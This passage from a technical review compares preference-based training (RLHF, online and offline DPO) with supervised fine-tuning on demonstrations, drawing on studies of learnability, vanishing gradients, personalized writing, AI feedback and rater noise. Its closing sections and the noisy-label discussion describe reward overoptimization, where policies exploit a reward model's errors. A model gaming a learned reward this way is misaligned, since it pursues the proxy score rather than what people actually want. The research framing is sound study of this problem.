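*SuperHF* fine-tunes a model to imitate those of its own outputs that a reward model trained on human preferences scores highly, as did the rejection sampling in Llama 2. If such methods match RLHF, the gain over supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations comes from the preference judgments and the model's own samples, not from reinforcement learning.

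*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the appearance of the tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning adapted much better than models trained on demonstrations. This shows that a reliable check on a model's own attempts can teach more than copying does, but it doesn't show that people judge well, because a program checked the attempts.

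*TruthRL* (2025) qualifies the claim. It accepts that SFT tends to memorize, but argues that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, can raise accuracy without preventing hallucination. This fits Kang and colleagues' result, because a reward that treats "I don't know" as an error encourages guessing. An experiment testing whether the algorithm matters would also have to run SFT on the same checked attempts used for reinforcement learning.

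An explanation competes with the judging advantage if it could account for preference feedback beating SFT even when raters judge no better than they write, and if it would also make that win weak evidence that they judge better. Other explanations are compatible with a judging advantage and may add to its effect.

| Account | What raters must be able to do | Relation to the judging advantage | Evidence |
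|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model lacks | Recognize false answers | Can hold beside it | Strong for questions answered from memory, though careful demonstrations also help |
| Errors that build up | Prefer the output that went less wrong | Can hold beside it | Plausible in long games, weaker in short texts |
| Evidence about mistakes | Spot errors the model makes | Can hold beside it | Sound in theory, mixed in tests |
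| Making good outputs more frequent | Tell their good work from their average work | Competes if the ceiling on imitation is the demonstrator's best work, and is a judging advantage if it is his average | Follows from the RLHF objective, and fits *SuperHF* |
| Length and style | Nothing beyond liking longer or smoother text | Competes | A third to two-thirds of the preference in two studies |

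## Experiments that hold the preference data fixed

The learnability gap is another possible reason why RLHF beats SFT, and researchers can test for it without measuring anyone's skill. They train a policy on the same set of comparisons in two ways. In offline training, they train the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does. In online training, they fit a reward model to the comparisons, have the policy generate new outputs, and train the policy on the reward model's scores for those outputs.

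Online training usually outperforms offline training. Even *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which argues for offline methods, accepts that online training may often do better. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is odd. The reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, and processing data cannot add information to it. The policy's new outputs add no human judgments either, because the reward model labels them.

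### Why the two routes should tie

Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes produce the same policy under ideal conditions, however many comparisons there are. The main conditions are that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model can express the same set of scores as the policy.

The argument relies on the fact that any policy can also serve as a scorer. Its score for an output is how much more probable it makes that output than the SFT model does:

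r_π(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

1. DPO fits these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. Call the best-fitting policy π̂.
2. A reward model that can express the same scores, fitted to the same comparisons, arrives at the same scores.
3. The best policy for a reward r is π_SFT · e^(r/β) / Z. With these scores, e^(r/β) equals π̂ / π_SFT, so the SFT terms cancel and the result is π̂.

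Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that DPO had already found. If online training wins in practice, one of the conditions must fail.

### The gap in practice

Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' study. They trained models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 117,000 examples, then trained it for one pass over about 93,000 comparisons. The reward model started from the same SFT model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that outputs a single number.

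The online version used DPO as well, so the optimizer was the same on both routes:

1. The policy writes 25 summaries of each post.
2. The reward model ranks them.
3. The top and bottom summaries form a new pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, with the same settings as before.

GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries on 600 posts, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs. Online training from the SFT model beat offline DPO with the same number of training steps. Training the offline policy further online also beat giving it a second offline pass. When the researchers cut the number of comparisons, online training still led by 10 to 12 points in win rate. Sampling error on 600 posts is about 2 points, which is too small to explain that lead.

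Swamy and colleagues tuned their offline DPO baseline until it scored well above earlier published results. The gain over this baseline didn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments. A round of online training also improved the offline policy on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimize, which the researchers computed without a judge.

### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations for the gap. They argue that none accounts for all of it, though they don't claim to rule out a contribution from any of them.

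A policy might learn more from its own outputs than from other models' outputs. Swamy and colleagues answer that a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels the policy's outputs, so a learner could in principle compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. The samples therefore add no information, but they could still make the existing information easier for a real training algorithm to use.

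Offline methods might also be worse at keeping the policy close to the SFT model. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit penalty to DPO for drifting from that model did not close the whole gap, and some methods without such a penalty do well. Swamy and colleagues also used the same form of penalty on both routes.

Another possibility is that redundant data make the search for a good policy easier, much as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even when the solution is fixed. If so, adding more redundant data should raise the win rate. But when the researchers nearly tripled the online training data by adding posts from the SFT set, the win rate barely changed.

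Reward models might make better use of varied data. The Reddit comparisons cover summaries from many different systems, so the researchers built a narrower dataset of pairs written by the SFT model and judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training still improved the offline policy, but online training from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabeling the same kind of samples. The result also suggests that part of the usual gap between online training and offline DPO arises because the original comparisons don't resemble what the policy writes.

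The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar outputs. The researchers tested a reward model against policies used as scorers on held-out comparisons of familiar kinds of output. The reward model predicted the choices best and was also best at picking summaries in best-of-n with large n. Better generalization to unfamiliar outputs doesn't explain this advantage on familiar ones.

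### A simple score and a complicated policy

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that the reward is simpler to learn than the policy. A reward model scores a finished summary once, but a policy has to choose each token with the rest of the summary in mind. In the simplest case, with β = 1 and no SFT model to stay close to, the value of adding token a to a partial text s is

Q(s, a) = log Σ e^(r(y)), summed over every complete text y that begins with s followed by a

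A policy has to represent this sum at every step, even if r itself is simple. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A network can learn the reward just by learning that reaching the goal without crossing a wall is better than anything else, but to learn the policy directly, it needs evidence about which way to turn in every cell.

Their account also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when the networks are large enough to express both. If so, fitting a reward model tends to find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for a simple reward, whereas offline training searches all policies. The theorem that the two routes tie doesn't capture this difference because it assumes that both search the same space completely. In the NeurIPS version, Swamy and colleagues conclude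 that the online route needs less data.

If this is right, the gap should disappear when writing is no harder to learn than scoring, and the researchers tested two such cases.

One experiment shortened the task to two-word summaries, which leaves little to plan. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries and chose the better one in each. Online training improved on the offline policy by only about one point.

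In the other, they used ROUGE-L, which counts shared words only when they come in the same order. A network needs the reference to score a summary this way, and if it has the reference, it can simply write it out. Online training brought no gain over offline DPO. A second offline pass raised the score slightly, so the offline policy had not reached a ceiling.

Both results fit the explanation, but they have other possible causes. The policy wrote its 25 candidates with very little randomness, so many of its two-word summaries were probably identical, which would leave the reward model few distinct ones to choose from. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may judge summaries poorly because it can't see the reference.

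Swamy and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They conclude that scoring summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Noise in the human labels could also produce this pattern if it limited reward models of every size equally.

The steady lead of 10 to 12 points is weaker evidence. Their explanation implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but the experiment only reduced the amount of data. They infer that the dataset is far too small to determine a good policy, which may be true, but they didn't observe it.

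### Scoring without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can learn to score good outputs highly without also learning to write them. Their result contradicts one version of this explanation, that a policy is a worse scorer than a reward model because it must learn to write good outputs in order to score them highly.

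A policy's score for an output depends on the ratio π / π_SFT, so an output can score high and still be very unlikely. Suppose the SFT model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts. With β = 1, the policy can score correct answers one point above wrong ones by raising that chance by a factor of at most e, to about 2.7 in a billion. It would then rank every correct answer above every wrong one while still almost never producing a correct answer.

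Researchers trained a Pythia model with about one billion parameters on the round-trip problem that Leike and colleagues used as an illustration. The training data were pairs of valid and invalid trips. When the trained model was used to score new pairs, it ranked 99.3% of them correctly, compared with 98.0% for a reward model, but it did not generate any valid trips.

Razin and colleagues instead blame sensitivity to particular words. When training raises a policy's score for one answer, it can lower the score for another answer that means the same thing in different words. They trained a reward model and a policy on answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then tested both on paraphrases. The reward model ranked every pair correctly, while the policy ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. In tests with ordinary chat data and six language models, reward models also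 held up better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On math and code, which were new subjects for these models, policies did as well or better.

This weakens the claim that policies score badly because writing is hard, but it isn't evidence against the learnability gap. The trip experiment clearly shows this gap, because a network learned from the same comparisons to judge trips almost perfectly but not to write any.

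### When the reward is the harder thing to learn

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even with unlimited data, training a reward model first can do better or worse than training the policy directly on preferences, depending on whether the networks can express the true reward and the best policy.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
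|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Tie | DPO does as well or better |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does as well or better | Either can win |

They checked the unequal cases on a 774-million-parameter model by freezing parts of the policy or the reward model, and the results matched. They think the policy is usually the weaker of the two because it has to learn the value of every partial text. That would explain why small reward models often work well enough.

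They also prove that a reward model can need fewer comparisons than DPO. Suppose a network describes outputs with d features and people care about only k of them. In a task with two-token outputs, the squared error of a reward model can shrink in proportion to k·log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The error of a policy trained with DPO shrinks no faster than d/n, because mixing the reward with the SFT model's probabilities hides how few features matter.

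This advantage may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in practice. With 4,096 features, the reward model would need between a third and two-thirds as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. The method that achieves this rate is also impractical to compute, and the practical version is only guaranteed a slower rate. Still, in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO policies when data were scarce.

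*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to train a policy on a fitted reward model, also concludes that learning the reward first helps in some settings but not all.

### A near-replication, with worse raters

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran a similar experiment on conversations with a chat assistant. They also used Pythia models, but a larger reward model served as the rater and later evaluated the results, so they knew the true reward exactly. Again, a fitted reward model recovered the rater's preferences more accurately than a DPO policy.

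They then separated two parts of online training, the reward model and the policy's own outputs. Their method, DP3O, fits a reward model and uses it to estimate how likely the rater was to prefer each answer in the original pairs. The policy learns from those probabilities and the rater's choices, but never trains on its own outputs.

They also flipped some of the rater's labels at random. The table shows average win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

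| Share of labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Online DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and online training, so the reward model accounts for a good part of the online advantage. The rest probably comes from training on the policy's own outputs, an explanation that Swamy and colleagues discount. Online training needed all three rounds to get ahead. After one round, its win rate was 41.2%, well below offline DPO's.

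*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence that training on a policy's own outputs helps. For an image generator, online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points. The paper's explanation is that the online pairs better match the model's current outputs. Supervised training on only the preferred images did worse than the preference methods, which suggests that the rejected images also carried useful information.

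The rows with noisy labels in Zhang and colleagues' table connect the learnability gap to rater quality. Flipping a share ε of the labels has the same effect as Cai and Li's inattentive users, with attentiveness η = 1 − 2ε. Flipping 30% of labels gives η = 0.4, and flipping 45% gives η = 0.1.

With η = 0.4, online training still beat offline DPO. With η = 0.1, online training produced a policy much worse than the SFT model it started from, while offline DPO still improved slightly on that model. The reward model had learned mostly noise, and online training then selected the answers that the reward model overrated most. Being able to learn scores easily therefore helps a network only if the labels are good enough. Random flips are less serious than a mistaken preference that labelers share, because more labels would average the flips out.

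### What would connect this to demonstrations

Both routes in these experiments use comparisons, so the results don't show whether comparisons beat demonstrations. The table sorts the methods by the type of human input and how the policy learns from it.

| Human input | Train the policy directly | Fit a reward model first |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SFT | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Comparisons | Offline DPO | Online DPO or RLHF |

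Swamy and colleagues compare the two methods in the bottom row. The usual claim that RLHF beats SFT compares methods that differ in both data and training route. If the route explained the whole win, a reward model fitted to demonstrations should do about as well as RLHF, and human comparisons would be unnecessary. Swamy and colleagues cite studies in which such a reward model beat SFT on language tasks. Similarly, D-REX beat its demonstrators in simulated games without human comparisons.

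Contrasting demonstrations with the policy's own outputs may not be enough to improve on imitation. SPIN, a 2024 method, treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison and the policy's attempt as the loser. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same average update as SFT. The policy's attempts add a term to the update, but on average this term is the gradient of the policy's total probability over all outputs. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

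In the selection model, a reward that is easy to learn would let a developer approach the raters' pooled r with fewer comparisons, but it would not raise that r. If the raters can't rank outputs that are better than their own, the reward model still has to extrapolate to those outputs from the raters' judgments of worse ones, as T-REX did.

Telling these effects apart would take a trial that fills all four cells of the table with data from the same people, who spend equal time writing and comparing. Researchers would also need to measure how well each person ranks outputs that are better than their own, and repeat the trial with more and less skilled raters. If the reward model's lead over direct training were the same for demonstrations and comparisons, the lead would come from the networks. If comparisons gained more over demonstrations when raters were better at ranking work above their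 own level, the judging advantage would be contributing too.

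## Comparisons in which imitation wins

Most trials so far favor preference feedback over imitation. In a smaller group, demonstrations do better, or training on judgments fails unless the policy is first trained on demonstrations. Poor judging explains few of these cases. In several, the judgments came from a program or a game's score, and demonstrations still mattered more.

In the selection model, choosing among an imitator's outputs gives an expected quality of m + c(n)·r·s. A better judge raises only r, the judge's accuracy. Imitation wins mainly when good demonstrators have already made the average quality m high, or when the policy's outputs vary so little in quality (s near zero) that the judge has almost nothing to choose between.

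### Games the agent cannot stumble into

In a hard exploration problem, a learner has to do many things right before a judge has anything to reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores nothing until he crosses a room full of hazards and reaches a key, and an agent that acts at random almost never gets there. A rater can only rank what the agent happens to do, so if both clips show it wandering near the start, even a rater who knows the game well should rate them as equal.

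Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether demonstrations solve this problem. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine games of each. The combined method works as follows:

1. The agent learns to copy the expert's moves.
2. It plays, and a judge compares pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play.
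3. A reward model learns from the comparisons.
4. The agent trains on that reward, while an extra term in its objective keeps it close to the expert's choices in the situations the expert faced. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

In one variant, the researchers also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert and automatically labeled the expert's clip as better, which took no rater time. In most runs the judge was a program that preferred the clip with more points. The table gives average scores with 6,800 of these simulated comparisons. The last column gives the scores when the automatic labels were added.

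| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from extra comparisons | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
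| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

Demonstrations helped most in the first four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contained none, and the judge called those pairs ties. For example, if one clip in 10,000 showed the agent scoring, the 13,600 clips in a full run would include only one or two such clips. The judge's labels, though never wrong, therefore provided almost no information.

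The human time needed for comparisons and demonstrations is very different in these games from what it is in summarization. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. The expert's recordings last about 12 minutes for Private Eye and 20 for Montezuma's Revenge, though these times exclude the time the expert had spent getting good at the games. Across the nine games, Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

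Private Eye was the study's one clear win for imitation. According to the paper's main text, the combined method beat pure imitation in every other game, though the abstract counts seven games out of nine. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation hurt performance badly unless the researchers also added the automatic labels.

Demonstrations can also hold an agent back. The expert played Enduro badly, and agents that had seen his games did worse than agents that learned from comparisons alone. In Breakout, he never tunneled through the wall to bounce the ball behind it, which is the best strategy, and labeling his clips as better hurt the agent.

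Raters could in principle make up for poor exploration by rewarding the agent for heading in a promising direction. This worked for Christiano and colleagues on Enduro, where contractors rewarded the agent for approaching the car in front. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program with contractors, the contractors seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was exploring in a particular direction, but the agents got stuck repeating the rewarded movement. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked down clips in which the character died, a penalty the game itself doesn't have, and the agent became passive.

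Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, found a similar problem with human feedback in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. With 15 minutes of a person's time, learning from comparisons produced a successful policy in one run out of three. In the other two runs, the policy learned only to hover, so the person never saw a landing to prefer. An imitation learner did learn to land, but it often crashed or missed the target. The spacecraft is very hard to control, so people give poor demonstrations.

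Rahtz and colleagues' own method let the user decide which behaviors would be compared. The user first taught the craft four simple maneuvers, such as flying steadily to the left. To demonstrate a landing, the user then repeatedly watched a short preview of each maneuver and picked one, until the craft was down. Each pick was both a step in the demonstration and a comparison between the chosen preview and the others. After eight such landings, the trained policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. The test favored this method, though, because it got about an hour more than the other two methods, which was spent teaching the four maneuvers.

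### When every attempt earns the same score

Exploration is one way to end up with nothing to rank. A language model can have the same problem when all its answers to a prompt are about equally bad. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇V(x) = E[(r(x, y) − V(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where V(x) is the average reward of the policy's outputs for the prompt x. Each output's probability goes up or down according to how far its reward is above or below that average. If every output scores 0.2, then V(x) is also 0.2 and every term is zero. The policy stays where it is, whether 0.2 is nearly perfect or terrible. SFT does not stall in this way, because it keeps pushing towards the demonstrated answer for as long as the policy finds that answer unlikely.

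Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the problem also arises when the scores are merely close together. For outputs of up to L tokens,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · SD^(2/3)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's outputs, and γ measures how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. If SD falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound on the update falls by a factor of 100.

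They then looked for such prompts in seven text-generation tasks, using two small pretrained models. In three of the tasks, the rewards for many prompts were low and nearly identical. For instance, a model asked to answer questions about a passage often just continued the passage. The more of these prompts a task had, the worse reinforcement learning did compared with SFT.

Bad luck in sampling could have caused the same pattern, so Razin and colleagues ruled it out with classification tasks that had only a few possible answers, which let them compute the exact update instead of estimating it from samples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the examples where rewards barely varied, while SFT solved them quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/SD², while the time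 SFT needs grows no faster than ln(1/SD). Ignoring constants, those quantities are 10,000 and 4.6 when SD is 0.01.

A few demonstrations were enough for reinforcement learning to work well. On the question-answering task, Razin and colleagues first ran SFT on 1% of the training inputs, for 40% of the usual number of steps. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after SFT on all the inputs. This agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that moving less than a tenth of the budget to SFT rescued comparison training in math. It also helps explain why developers run SFT first, since the early demonstrations give the policy some good answers to compare with its bad ones. However, Razin and colleagues did not use rewards learned from human feedback, and their models were small even for 2024.

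Variation can also run out late in training, after the model has learned most of the task from demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks about failed GPU training runs. In each task, the model is given settings and log excerpts and must name the fault and give the corrected values. A program grades the answer and gives partial credit.

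The researchers started with a three-billion-parameter model and ran SFT on 1,200 tasks with perfect answers. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The table shows average scores out of 1 on hard tasks and on tasks with variants and wording that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Training | Hard tasks | Unfamiliar variants |
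|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Supervised fine-tuning gained about 52 points on a 100-point scale. Reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points on the hard tasks, the comparison that Sagtani and Garg had specified in advance, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51. It added 0.33 points on the unfamiliar variants (0.02 to 0.68).

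The model still had about 17 points to gain on the hard tasks, and the judge was a program that graded every answer correctly. Sagtani and Garg suspect that the remaining errors were too consistent to learn from. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not mastered, its three test attempts got identical scores. If all eight answers in a training group earn 0.75, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

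They call this a hypothesis, and it probably isn't the whole explanation. If a model gets its usual score on a task 90% of the time, three attempts will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time, so many training groups would have contained some variation. Training was also very short, at 60 steps, and used a deliberately low learning rate.

The study is also limited to one model, one training seed and one narrow kind of task, and its computing cost $8.69. The program that generated the tasks also produced the demonstrations, so they were always right, which human writers can't match. A judge could not have identified better answers than these, so reinforcement learning could only help the model catch up with the demonstrations.

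Results from larger trials are more mixed. Raghavendra and colleagues also gained little by adding comparisons to SFT in math, the task most like Sagtani and Garg's, but they gained more on other tasks. Reinforcement learning did much better than SFT when Chu and colleagues changed the rules of a task. Sagtani and Garg's only detectable gain also came on unfamiliar variants, but it was tiny.

### Writing like one particular person

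Demonstrations work better than comparisons for someone who wants a model to write emails in his own voice. He can supply perfect demonstrations without any special skill, because whatever he writes is in his style by definition. He would recognize his own style in a comparison, but a chat model rarely writes that way, so he would mostly choose between two emails that sound equally unlike him. Preference data from other people wouldn't capture his style either, because it usually pools the choices of many raters, and a reward model fitted to it learns what people in general like.

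Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method called DITTO that needs fewer than ten demonstrations.

1. Run SFT briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Have the current policy write several outputs for each demonstrated prompt.
3. Count each demonstration as better than all of these outputs, and count outputs from later versions of the policy as better than those from earlier versions.
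4. Train the policy with DPO on the resulting pairs, then return to step 2.

With seven demonstrations and ten outputs for each, the first round yields 70 pairs, and nobody has to compare anything.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately for each of 20 writers, using seven texts per writer. GPT-4 then judged which of two outputs was closer to the writer's real work. Against the other methods, DITTO won 72% of comparisons on emails and blog posts and 83% on news articles. SFT on the same texts won 57% and 74%, respectively.

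In a second test, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails. They then compared emails that five systems had written for new tasks, without knowing which system had written each one.

| System | Win rate against the others |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| SFT on the participant's emails | 55.5% |
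| DITTO | 68.8% |

Although OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a great deal of human feedback, participants liked its unprompted emails least. Participants who started from a GPT-4 draft often rewrote nearly half of it. The sample was small, and it was unusual because the researchers recruited on Twitter and many participants were PhD students. But each system took part in 128 comparisons, and DITTO's lead over every other system was statistically significant.

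DITTO trains on demonstrations but uses a preference-training method, so its success supports imitation's data and not its training method. It beat SFT because it also used the policy's own outputs as examples to move away from. Its lead also depended on how the reference model was handled. When the researchers updated that model along with the policy in every round, as the similar method SPIN does, the win rate in their ablation tests fell from 70.1% to 45.8%.

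Shaikh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of human input directly and report that demonstrations were about ten times as sample-efficient as pairwise preferences for an individual user. However, Scheurer and colleagues' annotators needed about three times as long to write a summary as to compare two. If the same ratio held for emails, demonstrations would still be about three times as efficient per hour.

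DITTO assumes that nothing the model writes can be better than the demonstration. That is reasonable for personal style, where the goal is to match the demonstrator, so it does no harm that imitation can't surpass them. It would be a poor assumption for a task that the demonstrator does badly.

### A strong judge behind a weak demonstrator

Developers who replace people with language models have to decide which model writes the demonstrations and which one judges. Many open projects used GPT-3.5 to write demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to judge. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations.

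The researchers fine-tuned several open models in two ways, using about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One group had SFT on 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 choosing between the demonstrator's answer and the model's own for each of those. The other group had only SFT, on all the prompts. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to DaVinci003's on 805 separate instructions.

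When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, AI feedback raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points. For Mistral 7B, the gain was 14.4 points with DPO and at most 3.4 with PPO, though limited computing may have held PPO back. But the paper reports a gain of about 20 points from SFT on GPT-4's answers without any feedback. Across the models, SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the feedback pipeline. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing, and the same was true when Claude did both.

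These results fit the argument for preferences better than they first seem to. Preferences add information that demonstrations lack when the judge knows more than the demonstrator, so the gain should disappear when the same party does both jobs equally well, as it did here. It was a mistake to credit the feedback stage with an improvement that better demonstrations could also have produced. LIMA had provided similar evidence with carefully chosen answers from human writers.

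Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The demonstrator's answers cluster around the 80th place and the student's around the 40th. One learner copies 500,000 of the demonstrator's answers, and another learns from 500,000 correctly judged pairs of the student's answers. The second learner improves on the student but stays well below the first, because its pairs contain hardly any excellent answers. If the student's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 places, for example, only about one in 30,000 reaches the 80th place.

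Poor samples can't fully explain the result for the real models, though. In the feedback pipeline, one answer in every pair came from the demonstrator, so the model did see answers better than its own. Sharma and colleagues also swapped the data between two models and found that the win rate depended far more on which model they trained than on whose answers it learned from. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% after training on pairs that included answers from the much weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's.

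The evaluation may also have favored imitation. GPT-4 both wrote the winning demonstrations and graded the results, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to overrate text that reads like a language model's. A student that had copied GPT-4's style might have gained from this even where its answers were no better. Using Claude as demonstrator and grader does not remove the problem, because Claude may favor its own style too. However, the feedback pipeline also had an advantage, because it trained on the preferences of the same model that graded it.

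Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback. People who write demonstrations in bulk may lack the knowledge or incentive to give a detailed and insightful answer to every question, though they may still prefer such an answer when they see one. A language model, by contrast, can need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to process both. Sharma and colleagues also cite evidence that language models are often better at generating answers than at telling good ones from bad.

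## Human raters on tasks beyond their skill

In most of the trials so far, raters could tell good work from bad at least some of the time. Preference feedback is most attractive for tasks where demonstrations are hard to get, but those tasks are also the most likely to be beyond the raters' skill. Raters who can neither do a task nor judge it well may choose almost at random, or they may consistently prefer answers that look good, whether or not they are. They may also judge some features well, such as clarity, and others badly, such as accuracy. As in the selection model, more labels help against random errors but not against a mistake that all the raters share.

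### What random errors cost

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much M comparisons can improve a policy. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. If training may move the policy at most a Kullback–Leibler divergence of K from its starting point, its average quality rises by at most

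σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this formula limits how far the policy can search. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, which has a minimum of σ√(2K). A perfect judge gets close to this limit. Keeping the best of n samples produces a divergence of K = log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, K is 1.84 and the limit is 1.92σ, while the selection model gives a gain of 1.77σ.

The logarithm arises because the comparisons give no information about answers that appear in none of them. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3σ and a million allow up to 4.5σ, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit by about a third.

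Random errors don't change the form of this law. Aouad and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, however noisy they are, a learner with enough comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit. The learner has raters compare every pair in a set of answers once, then scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins. As the set grows, the errors average out, as they do when the selection model pools many raters who err independently.

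The researchers also tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human raters. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and still fit them when the researchers added noise to the labels.

The law describes what a careful learner can achieve, so it need not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which online training on very noisy labels left a policy far worse than the SFT model. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow only as fast as log(pM). A developer who trains further than the data support will mostly select for errors.

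### How quality falls as the reward rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the characteristic shape of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive for the number of measurements this takes, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, as the standard of true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

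They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. True quality, counted from the starting policy's average, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how fast quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in RLHF.) Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. If a better reward model halves β, both the distance to the peak and the gain there double.

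The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

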